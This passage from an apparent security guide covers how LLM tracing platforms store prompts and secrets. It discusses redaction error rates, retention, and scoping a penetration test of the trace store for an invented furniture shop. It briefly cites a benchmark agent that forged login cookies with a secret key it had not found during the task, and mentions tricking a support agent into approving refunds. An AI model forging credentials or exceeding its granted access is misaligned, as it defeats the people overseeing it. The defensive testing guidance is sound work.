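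Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications* claims that this option ensures "nothing unmasked can be stored", but the raw files and the default setting make that false. Operators can set Langfuse to drop traces when masking fails, but an attacker could then act without leaving a record by slowing the masking service until it fails, perhaps with very long prompts.

LangSmith's gateway can redact a request before it reaches the model provider, which also protects against leaks like Together AI's. But LangChain's *Data policy* lists several gaps. The gateway doesn't scan system prompts, the model's replies or traces that the application sends straight to LangSmith. Requests still go through if a scanner fails and, by default, if scanning takes more than two seconds. The furniture shop's courier token would bypass the gateway because the application adds it after the model has replied.

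| Where the filter runs | Who has already received the raw text | What happens if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse's Python library | The application only | The library drops the batch |
| LangSmith's library | The application only | A client without the filter sends everything |
| OpenTelemetry Collector | The application and the collector | Unlisted fields disappear, but text that matches no blocked pattern passes |
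| Langfuse server | The application, any collector, the Langfuse server, blob storage and the masking service | Langfuse stores the text unmasked by default |
| LangSmith gateway | The application and the gateway | The request continues by default |

The library is the best place to start redacting, as Langfuse also recommends. A collector that passes only allowed fields is a useful second filter for applications whose developers forgot to redact in the library.

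### How detectors find secrets and personal data

The simplest detectors search for text in a known format. For example, LangChain's *Redact secrets from traces* shows how to find OpenAI-style keys by searching for `sk-` followed by at least 20 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. This is fast but misses secrets without a fixed format, which may include the courier token. LangChain also gives a sample function that redacts the value of any field named exactly `token`, so it would miss a field called `courier_token`.

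A pattern can also miss a key because of the characters at the key's edge. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from an open-source scanner's rules and placed them in different surroundings. The scanner found at least 99.8% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Some rules match only if a word ends where the key ends, and a hyphen doesn't count as part of a word. This would affect about one in 64 tokens of one common type.

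An *entropy test* measures how unpredictable a string is. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up by character *i*, its entropy in bits per character is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

An entropy test scores a string by how varied its characters are. The string `aaaaaaaa` scores 0, and a string that uses 16 different characters equally often scores 4. Randomly generated keys score high, so this test could find the courier token without a specific rule for it. But it also flags file checksums and random order IDs, and it can miss a password such as `summer2026`. LangChain left entropy tests out of its gateway to avoid redacting ordinary text.

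Language-model detectors use the surrounding words. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small model to flag a 16-digit number after "My credit card number is" but not after "Your order number is". A company can also ask a general LLM to find personal data, but this costs more, and if an outside provider runs the LLM, that provider also receives the raw text.

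### Measured error rates

Researchers measure secret detectors by *recall*, the share of real secrets a detector finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. No one appears to have published such measurements on production traces from an observability platform, so the closest evidence comes from chats and simulated agents.

Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic agent sessions. Replacing detected credentials with labelled placeholders still let 23.5% of the planted credentials leak, because some were split up or embedded in longer text. At least one credential leaked from every session. Their own method, which also tracks related pieces of text across a session, leaked none.

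In the same study, generic redaction cut the agents' success rate on a set of tasks to 2.5% because it removed file paths the models needed from their input. Redacting only the stored trace doesn't affect the agent.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real ChatGPT conversations about code for secrets. Pattern matching flagged 1,380 conversations, many of which contained only placeholders for the user to fill in. A classifier narrowed these to 209, and a manual check found real secrets in 111 of them (53%), although the classifier had been 99.7% accurate on synthetic examples. Nobody knows how many secrets the pattern matching missed.

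Results vary widely for Presidio, an open-source tool that LangSmith's gateway uses to find names and places. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), its recall was 75%, but about three-quarters of the items it flagged were false alarms, partly because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *SurrogateShield* (2026) lists API keys as outside Presidio's scope, so a company that uses Presidio to remove addresses needs something else to remove credentials.

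Other tools have similar trade-offs. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on legal and medical text, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine secret scanners on web application code.

| Text tested | Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agent sessions | Labelled placeholders | 76.5% | Not reported |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | Patterns and a classifier | Unknown | 53% |
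| Maths tutoring chats | Presidio | 75% | 25% |
| Multilingual benchmark, most sensitive items | Presidio | 7% | Not reported |
| Legal and medical text | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 64–67% | 25–27% |
| Web application code | SecretSifter, the best of nine scanners | 78% | 86% |

Hsu and Berlin report better figures, but these depend heavily on what counts as personal data. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. Their model then found 98% of the credit card numbers in a synthetic benchmark, while two larger models found 69% and 57%. It found 92% of US social security numbers when scored against their own labels, but 24% when scored against the benchmark's original labels. They had removed many examples with no context to identify the number, and had trained their model on labels made by the same rules.

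Even with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an application with 50,000 requests a day could get up to 50 false alarms a day for each type of data.

### How retention changes the number of secrets

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an application handles 50,000 requests a day, 0.1% of them contain one secret each, and the platform keeps traces for 90 days. The number of secrets in the store is:

requests per day × share with a secret × share the filter misses × days kept

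Without redaction, this gives 50,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 90 = 4,500.

| Redaction | Secrets in a 90-day store | Secrets in a 7-day store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 350 |
| Catches 95% | 225 | About 18 |
| Catches 76.5%, as in Xia and Park's test | About 1,058 | About 82 |

Cutting retention from 90 days to 7 removes 92% of the stored secrets without a filter needing to recognise any of them. It also limits the damage if a filter fails unnoticed. A 95% catch rate is higher than every recall figure in the earlier table, so a company shouldn't assume its filter reaches that rate unless it has measured it.

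The total of 18 covers only the main store. If the company makes nightly backups and keeps them for 30 days, the oldest backup contains traces up to 37 days old, and about 93 secrets survive in total. If it also exports every trace to cloud storage and never deletes the files, more than 900 secrets accumulate there in a year. If redaction runs inside the Langfuse server, the raw files in blob storage still contain all 350 secrets from the past week.

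Datasets are harder to count because engineers may copy traces into test sets and keep the copies for years after the originals expire. Each copy needs its own deletion date, as Together AI's test samples did.

Short retention also protects less against an intruder who keeps access. Someone who reads the 7-day store every day for 90 days sees 97 days of traces, which contain about 240 secrets even with 95% redaction.

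Finally, a filter's mistakes are uneven. If it has no rule for the courier's tokens, it misses all of them, so the 18 remaining secrets could all be copies of one working token. The attacker who copied Cursor's traces needed only a few credentials to gain further access.

### Limits on credentials

One way to make a stolen credential less useful is to give applications write-only platform keys, as described earlier, and keep separate keys for the few programs that read traces.

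A spending cap limits the bill for a stolen provider key, but only if the provider enforces it. LangChain offers spending limits in its gateway, but a thief who copies the provider key can avoid them by calling the provider directly. A cap also can't protect files the key can open. It is best to give the observability platform its own provider key with a low cap. If the platform shared a key with the furniture shop's agent, a thief could use up the budget and take the agent offline.

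Short-lived tokens protect trace stores especially well because most of the text in them is old. If all 50 daily secrets in the example were tokens that expired after an hour, someone who copied the entire store would find only about two that still worked, even without redaction. A thief who reads live traffic could still use a token before it expires, and passwords that customers paste into a chat don't expire on this schedule.

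Many tools for agents still use long-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that can issue expiring tokens.

The best way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the trace. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists as an open research problem systems in which agents never directly hold long-lived secrets. The furniture shop's case is easier because its booking function could fetch the courier token itself instead of receiving it as an argument. The tracing library would then have no token argument to record.

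A company can also keep provider keys out of the platform by running automatic evaluations in its own systems and sending only the scores. It would lose the playground and have to maintain the evaluation code. This is worthwhile for a company that rarely uses those features, because the platform then has no stored provider key to steal. The company still has to keep the key out of its spans, where the OpenInference leak exposed users' keys.

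### Why deleting traces has a security cost

Honeycomb, a monitoring company, warns that filtering sensitive data can make problems harder to diagnose. If a customer tricks the furniture shop's agent into approving a refund, an engineer has to read the exact message to understand how the trick worked and prevent it from working again.

The text can also show what an agent did wrong. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that forged login cookies with a program's secret key. Two models reviewing the transcript flagged that the agent had not discovered the key during the task. If a filter had replaced the key with "REDACTED" throughout, a reviewer could have seen that the agent used a key but not whether it had found that key earlier.

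A *keyed hash* preserves some of this evidence. It uses a secret key to turn each sensitive value into a code. The same value always gets the same code, so a reviewer can see whether two steps used the same credential without learning what it was. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns that ordinary hashes are reversible in practice when there are few possible values. For example, an attacker could quickly hash all 100,000 five-digit order numbers and compare the results with the stored hashes. The collector's redaction processor supports keyed hashes, although its main sample configuration uses MD5, an ordinary hash.

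Retention is a harder choice because deleting traces early also deletes evidence. The thefts in the Dragos experiment began in mid-July but became public only in November. A company that keeps traces for 7 days and got a warning that late would no longer have the traces from July. It could still keep access logs and user IDs for a year, since they contain far less sensitive text, and use them to find out who read the traces and which customers to notify. But it couldn't tell each customer what the thief had read about them.

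Automatic monitoring needs less history, because a program can check each trace as it arrives and keep only the result. A company mainly needs old text for questions nobody thought to ask at the time, such as whether a newly discovered attack had worked before.

### Sampling, tiered access and separate encryption

Companies can keep some evidence without giving every intruder the whole archive.

| Method | What an intruder could get | What the team loses |
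|---|---|---|
| Keep the full text of one request in 20, chosen at random | 5% of the text, or 225 secrets in the 90-day example without redaction | The text of any particular attack, 95% of the time |
| Let most users see only timings, costs and IDs | Little from an ordinary login, but all the text from the database | Time, when someone needs approval to read the text |
| Encrypt the text with a key kept outside the platform | Unreadable text, unless the intruder also gets the key | Text search and automatic evaluation in the platform |

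Sampling works well for measuring typical quality but poorly for investigating rare attacks. A team can also keep every failed or suspicious request, though those may contain more sensitive text than average. LangSmith lets developers turn tracing off for selected requests, such as those from a customer with a zero-retention contract.

Tiered access would have helped against the stolen LangSmith and Langfuse sessions described earlier if the victim couldn't read the full text, but not against someone inside the vendor's cloud account.

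Separate encryption is the strongest of these methods and can also solve the backup problem. If the company uses a new encryption key each day and deletes each key after a week, every copy encrypted with a deleted key becomes unreadable, including those in backups and exports. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and it doesn't affect datasets that engineers made from decrypted text.

Applying separate encryption to every trace is probably too much work for most companies. The furniture shop could instead redact credentials in the library, keep text for 7 days, and keep timings and user IDs for 90 days. If it suspected an attack, it could pause deletion and move the relevant traces to a store that only its investigators can open.

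## How to include the tracing stack in a security assessment

A company can't know whether its redaction, retention limits and restricted keys work until somebody tests them. Security testers examine only systems that are *in scope*, meaning that the test's written permission and plan cover them.

If the scope of an assessment includes every system that receives the customer's text, the trace store becomes one of the main targets. For the furniture shop's support agent, a scope limited to what a user can reach would include only the website, the chat and the model behind it. A tester might then spend a week trying to make the agent break its €80 refund rule without ever opening the trace store, which holds the rule and thousands of customers' addresses.

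Past incidents support the wider scope. DeepSeek, Braintrust and Cursor lost control of data or keys through systems that ordinary users never saw.

### PCI DSS as a precedent

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards, and its scope depends on where the card data goes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) recommends assuming that every system is in scope until the company verifies otherwise. The company documents where it receives, stores, processes and sends card data. It then adds to the scope every system that connects to those places or could affect their security.

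The guidance sorts systems into three categories, and a system belongs to the highest one it fits. The last column applies the same categories to the furniture shop's customer text.

| PCI DSS category | Which systems belong to it | Equivalent in the shop's tracing stack |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder data environment | Those that store, process or transmit card data, or share a network segment with one that does | Tracing library, gateway, collector, Langfuse server, trace store, exports and backups |
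| Connected-to or security-impacting | Those that can connect to the card data environment, provide it with services or affect its security | The single sign-on system; a monitoring service that receives only timings |
| Out of scope | Those that hold no card data and can't reach it, even through another system | A stock-photo archive on a separate network |

The PCI Security Standards Council puts servers that store audit logs in the "connected-to" category, and also treats monitoring and backup tools that serve the card data environment as in scope. A trace store belongs one category higher because it holds the customer's text as well as a record of events. If a customer types her card number into a shop's chat and the tracing library records it, the trace store holds card data and PCI DSS can apply to it directly.

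Troy Leach, then the council's chief technology officer, gave a reason for this approach in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*. Breach investigators kept finding that companies hadn't known the compromised systems held card data. Similarly, the security team that discovered 400 days of prompts at an outside logging service hadn't known they were stored there.

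The precedent has limits because customer text lacks the fixed format that lets a company search a system for card numbers and show that it has none. Customer text can also pass through a long chain of suppliers, as Notion's transcripts did, and a company can't test them all. PCI DSS handles this by requiring the company and its supplier to agree who is responsible for each requirement. The supplier's part remains in scope, but the supplier may arrange the assessment of that part.

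Companies must confirm their PCI DSS scope at least once a year. Annual checks are probably too infrequent for tracing, since a developer can add a new destination for traces by changing one setting. The 2017 guidance also predates most cloud-based tracing, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *New Information Supplement* announces later guidance for modern network architectures.

### Logs and traces in the main testing guides

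General testing guides rarely treat logs as something an attacker might steal. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the standard US government guide published as NIST SP 800-115, describes log review as a way to check whether security controls record the right information and to spot intrusions. Its section on log review doesn't cover who can read the logs. But its section on system settings mentions improper logging and backup settings, which gives a tester some reason to look into log access.

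OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guides to software security, released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide has 32 tests covering applications, models, infrastructure and data. OWASP doesn't mention logs, tracing or observability in any of the test titles. A tester could examine a trace store under "Testing for Sensitive Data Leak" or "Testing for Runtime Exfiltration", but would have to think of doing so themselves.

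OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which covers attacks on generative AI systems more broadly, recommends checking for "immutable logging of all prompts at all stages", for gaps in logging and for the integrity of logs and backups. Following this advice could leave a company with a larger archive of prompts for attackers to steal. The checklists include general tests of access control, but none specifically covers who can read the prompts once they are logged.

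Another OWASP project, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), does cover the protection of stored traces. It lists 191 testable requirements for use in penetration tests and audits, and version 1.0 has a chapter on monitoring and logging. A pre-release draft of that chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, calls for access controls, retention limits and masking before storage. It also requires that only authorised users can view an agent's reasoning traces.

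That draft would let companies record prompt and response text only after a security-relevant event, or with the user's consent and a documented legal basis. This contradicts the advice to log all prompts and conflicts with the way most teams debug LLM applications. If the furniture shop kept every conversation, it would fail the requirement, and its testers should record this as a risk the shop has accepted.

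OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends keeping an audit trail of an agent's actions, with parameters redacted as required, in storage the agent can't modify. HITRUST, which certifies security programmes, requires reviews, tests or audits to confirm that a company retains, protects and sanitises its AI logs according to its own policy. A tester who needs an established standard to justify examining the trace store can cite AISVS or HITRUST.

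### Arguments for leaving the tracing stack out

Listing the trace destinations, trying them without a login, and reviewing keys and roles would probably take a day or two, and could uncover a year of conversations protected only by an example password. The simplest argument for a narrow scope is cost. If the shop has paid for ten days of testing, each day on the trace store leaves one less for the agent itself, and a company with a very small budget may have to choose. But a system in scope doesn't need every test. PCI DSS likewise requires only the controls that suit a system's function and location.

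Another team may own the tracing platform, and a careless test could stop that team's monitoring. The tester needs that team's agreement and should run risky tests on a copy, since Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing on duplicates of production systems to avoid this kind of disruption. If the team refuses, the final report should list the platform as untested so that readers don't assume the lack of findings means it is secure.

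The vendor's audits can replace some of the shop's own testing, but the auditors don't know which of the shop's contractors can open a stored conversation.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A tester who opens real traces reads customers' messages without their consent, which adds to the exposure the assessment is meant to check. Testers should therefore do nearly all the work with invented records, and stop once they have shown that they could read real ones.

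### Permission to test a platform

A company that runs its own Langfuse server can authorise a test of it, but should also check its cloud provider's terms. With a hosted platform, the vendor owns the servers, and testing them without permission can break the contract and, in many countries, the law.

Langfuse publishes rules for researchers. They may use the free plan of its hosted service, and have to install their own copy if they need more capacity. They should read the detailed scope on Bugcrowd, a website for vulnerability reports, before they start. Langfuse is especially interested in missing permission checks that let someone reach another organisation's data. It doesn't accept reports about:

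- attacks that overload the service
- missing rate limits or security headers without a demonstrated effect
- the output of automated scanners that nobody has verified by hand
- phishing of Langfuse's staff or users, or tests that send them unsolicited messages

Many security companies begin a test with an automated scan, but its raw output would be useless here. The shop's tester could instead create two organisations on the free plan, put only invented data in both, and try to access one from the other.

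These rules are for people looking for flaws in Langfuse's software. They don't mention customers who want to check their own paid project. Listing the project's members, creating a restricted key and trying to read the shop's own traces with that key are ordinary uses of the product. The shop should get Langfuse's written permission before going further in a production project.

A private copy is useful for testing the software, but it may differ from the hosted service, which can run newer code on different network equipment. The attack on LangSmith's internal endpoints depended on how a Google load balancer handled an encoded slash, so testers might not have found it on a copy without that load balancer.

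A tester who finds a flaw in the platform itself also needs to take care when reporting it to the vendor. According to Langfuse's *Vulnerability Handling*, the company's engineers assess security reports within 24 hours. Staff who receive a report by email or through customer support direct the sender to Bugcrowd and don't ask for sensitive details of the attack in those channels.

### What a vendor's reports can replace

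Langfuse designs its vulnerability handling to meet SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor describes whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages information security. Langfuse also undergoes outside penetration tests.

| What the shop wants to know | Can the vendor's reports answer it? |
|---|---|
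| Does the vendor install fixes and limit its staff's access? | Largely, for the period the audit covers |
| Could another customer read the shop's traces? | Partly, if a penetration test covered tenant separation on a recent version |
| Which of the shop's contractors can read whole conversations? | No |
| Do the shop's traces contain working credentials? | No |
| Do deleted traces survive in the shop's own exports? | No |

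Vendor reports are strongest on matters the organization can't test itself, such as how the vendor controls its staff, but even there a clean report isn't proof. Although Langfuse undergoes penetration tests, independent researchers reported the flaw that let project members obtain provider keys.

The shop should ask for each report's scope, date, and any exceptions the auditor noted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* also advise customers to confirm that their contracts include audit requirements for vendors and that someone regularly verifies where their AI data is.

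### Finding every destination

A tester begins with an inventory of trace copies, since nobody can test a copy they don't know about. The tester has three places to look, and each shows things the others don't.

The tester reads the application's code to find which tracing libraries it uses and which functions they record. The tester also searches the list of installed packages, because a tracing library can be installed as a dependency of another package. In the furniture shop's code, the one-line marker above the booking function shows that the library may record the courier token.

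Environment variables show where the traces go and which keys the application uses. The tester can search for names such as `LANGFUSE_SECRET_KEY`, `LANGSMITH_API_KEY` and `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT`. The tester has to check each environment separately, since a test server may send traces to a service that production doesn't use. The variable names are enough for the inventory, so the tester doesn't need to copy the keys.

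Outgoing traffic can reveal undocumented destinations, such as a logging service left over from a hackathon. The tester sends made-up requests through the agent and records every address it contacts. Scarfone and colleagues note that encryption hides traffic content from testers, but the destination is usually enough for an inventory. The recording has to run for a while because libraries send traces in batches, and some record only a sample of requests.

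Traffic from one system shows only where the text goes next. A gateway or collector may forward it again, so the tester checks the traffic there too. For exports, alerts and automatic evaluation, the platform's settings pages are a better guide than traffic. The finished inventory should name an owner for every destination. The tester should send it to whoever wrote the scope, because it will probably include systems the scope left out.

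### Logins, roles and tenants

Next, the tester tries each address from outside the company. Scarfone and colleagues recommend doing external tests before internal ones, so that the tester doesn't yet have inside knowledge. Trying the connection is more reliable than reading the firewall's rules, because Docker can open a port that those rules appear to block.

The tester requests a list of traces from each service without logging in, and the service should refuse. They repeat the test on every interface the service offers, because MLflow's login once protected some endpoints but not the one that receives traces. They also try the vendor's published example passwords and check whether a stranger can create an account. If a database responds without a login, a table name is enough evidence of the exposure, so the tester doesn't need to read any rows.

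The tester then logs in with one account for each role and tries actions that role shouldn't allow. They also try to request a trace and change a prompt with a platform key that is supposed to be write-only. Finally, they revoke a key and try it again.

To check tenant separation on a self-hosted platform, the tester creates two organisations, puts an invented trace in one and tries to fetch it by ID from the other. The tester repeats this separately for member lists, prompts and exports, because Langfuse once protected traces but exposed members' names and email addresses.

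Single sign-on also needs end-to-end testing. Besides the account takeover that Snyk found, Langfuse has fixed a flaw that let people bypass a company's single sign-on requirement through the password-reset process, so the tester should try every other way to log in and check that departing employees lose access through all of them.

### Stored secrets and the addresses they go to

The platform may hold provider keys, export passwords and tokens for chat services. The tester lists these secrets and records who can use each one and who can change the address it is sent to. Listing who can view each secret isn't enough, because the Langfuse flaw that exposed provider keys to members depended on changing the address a key was sent to.

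A tester can use an invented key to check safely whether users can redirect a stored key to a server of their choice. The tester creates a model connection with the invented key and the address of a server they control. Logged in as an ordinary member, they then try to change the address to a second server they control without re-entering the key. If the key arrives at the second server, real keys are exposed to the same attack. The tester repeats the attempt as an administrator, because an intruder may have stolen an administrator's session.

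Every other setting that accepts an address needs a similar check for server-side request forgery. Langfuse has fixed such flaws in its webhooks and in its connections to blob storage and the analytics service PostHog. The tester can run a harmless server on the internal network and see whether the platform contacts it. This is safer than targeting a real internal service, where the request might change something or return real credentials.

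On a self-hosted platform, the tester can also check how the database stores the invented secrets. They should create one secret in the console and another through the API. Langfuse once left the blob storage secret unencrypted for connections created through the API, so a test in the console alone would have missed the problem.

### Following a marked secret

The tester sends invented secrets through the application and searches for them in every system on the inventory. A unique string such as `shoptest7Q4M9K2X` works well. Letters and digits are safest because programs may change other characters when storing them.

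Each route into the trace should have its own string. For the furniture shop, the tester could put one in the customer's message, one in an invented order, one in a handbook page and one in place of the courier token. If the string used as the courier token turns up in a Slack channel, the shop knows it came from the booking function. Some of the strings should also look like real keys or addresses, to test whether redaction catches them.

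The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns that logs end up in several places, with different retention and access at each stage. The tester therefore searches:

- the whole trace, including error messages and the events recorded during streaming, since LangSmith's library once hid the output field but not those events
- the raw files in blob storage as well as the database
- the logs of the gateway and the collector
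- scheduled exports, and datasets that engineers copied from traces
- alerts in chat channels and email
- a backup, after restoring it to an isolated machine

A plain text search can miss a string inside a compressed file, so the tester has to unpack the files first. The tester can only record what the shop sent to suppliers, such as the company that runs the grading model.

After the test, the shop could leave a canary credential in the trace store to warn it of later thefts.

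### Deletion and the record of who read a trace

The tester deletes the marked trace the way an employee would, then searches every location again. Any remaining copy is a finding unless the company's retention policy allows it. With 7-day retention and 30-day backups, the marker string can remain in backups for about 37 days without violating the policy. Most penetration tests end sooner, so the plan should name an employee to repeat the search after that period.

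Assessors should leave some traces to expire automatically, because manual and scheduled deletion may use different code, and one can fail while the other works.

The last check is whether the platform records who reads traces. Before deleting the marked trace, the tester opens it in the console, downloads it with a platform key, exports it and queries the database directly, noting the time of each read. The shop's staff then try to find all four events in their logs without seeing the tester's notes. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) explains that logging is hard to test, and that testing often means interviewing people or asking whether anyone detected the attacks. Searching the logs for reads made at known times gives a clearer answer.

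The logs should also attribute each action to the right person. Langfuse has fixed a flaw that could attribute project role changes to the wrong user. If the shop finds only the console visit, it would probably miss an attacker who used a stolen platform key or database password.

### A scope statement and two findings for the furniture shop

Suppose the furniture shop runs Langfuse on its own server, sends model requests through LiteLLM and exports its traces to cloud storage every night. A short scope statement could read as follows.

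> The test covers the support agent and every system that receives, stores or copies the text it handles, including the tracing library, the LiteLLM gateway, the Langfuse server and its databases, file storage, nightly exports, Slack alerts and backups. Testers may use the accounts and keys we create for them and change settings in the project called "security-test". They may not change live prompts or model connections, overload any system, or try credentials they find. They will use invented customers and orders. If they gain access to real traces, they may count them and list field names, but may not open them without approval from the shop's data protection officer. We have no authority over OpenAI's or the courier's systems, so testers will not attack them, but will record what we send to them and review our settings and contracts. If testers find another destination during the inventory,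 they will ask its owner for permission before testing it. The final report will list everything they did not test.

The tester might report the two findings below. All details are invented, and the ratings use the four levels that OWASP suggests in its red-teaming guide: critical, high, medium and low.

| | Courier token in traces | Trial server without a login |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester found | The marked token appears in the booking span, the raw files and the nightly export | Anyone on the internet can read and write traces on an old Phoenix server |
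| Who can read it | 22 people with Langfuse accounts, including 6 contractors | Anyone |
| Rating from the flaw alone | Medium, because a reader needs an account | Critical |
| What the traces contain | About 31,000 bookings with customers' addresses and a working courier token | 212 invented conversations and no credentials |
| Final rating | High | Medium |
| What to do | Replace the token today, change the function so that it fetches the token itself, and remove old copies | Shut the server down |

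Taking the contents into account reverses the order of the two findings. If the shop looked only at the flaws, it would fix the trial server first and might leave the token for the next quarter, even though a contractor with that token could change collections for any customer.

A rating based on contents can become outdated when the contents change. An engineer could connect the trial server to the live agent tomorrow, which would raise its rating to critical, so the written finding should include that condition. The trial server keeps a medium rating despite its harmless data because strangers can plant false traces there and may find another flaw to exploit.

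Testers can score this with CVSS, the system behind most public severity scores. A company can use its optional ratings to adjust a score to the importance of its own data. Public entries leave these ratings out because the people who write them can't know what each customer stores. For the courier token, the tester can also cite CWE-532, the standard catalogue number for sensitive information in log files, so that the shop's developers can look up the weakness.

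### How testers should handle traces

Testers can often prove access without reading anything private. A count of traces and a list of field names show the size of the problem, and opening the marked trace proves that the account can read full text. If the tester needs to know whether the live traces contain the real courier token, a shop employee who already has access can check. The tester shouldn't try the token, because if it works, they have entered the courier's system without permission.

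A tester's own tools can also make copies. Programs that intercept web traffic save every response, and screenshots may sync to a personal cloud account. Pasting a trace into an AI assistant sends the text to another provider and perhaps to another trace store, so testers who use one have to be especially careful. The shop should approve any such tool in advance.

Scarfone and colleagues treat the collection, storage, transmission and destruction of data as part of a tester's work. In practice, the tester keeps evidence in an encrypted folder, lists who can open it and sets a deletion date. The final report should describe a secret by its type and location instead of printing it, because many people may receive the report. After the shop has confirmed the fixes, the tester deletes the evidence, including the tools' saved sessions and any backups, and confirms the deletion in writing.

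The tester should label every test trace from the start, so that engineers don't copy one into a dataset or count it in their quality figures, and should delete these invented records afterwards. The tester should also remove the accounts, platform keys and model connections created for the test, since a forgotten key with full access would be a worse problem than many of the flaws the tester was looking for.

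If the tester finds signs of a real intruder, such as an unknown Slack workspace linked to the project, they should stop testing and call the shop's security contact. Further testing could overwrite logs that investigators will need, and would make it harder to tell the intruder's actions from the tester's.
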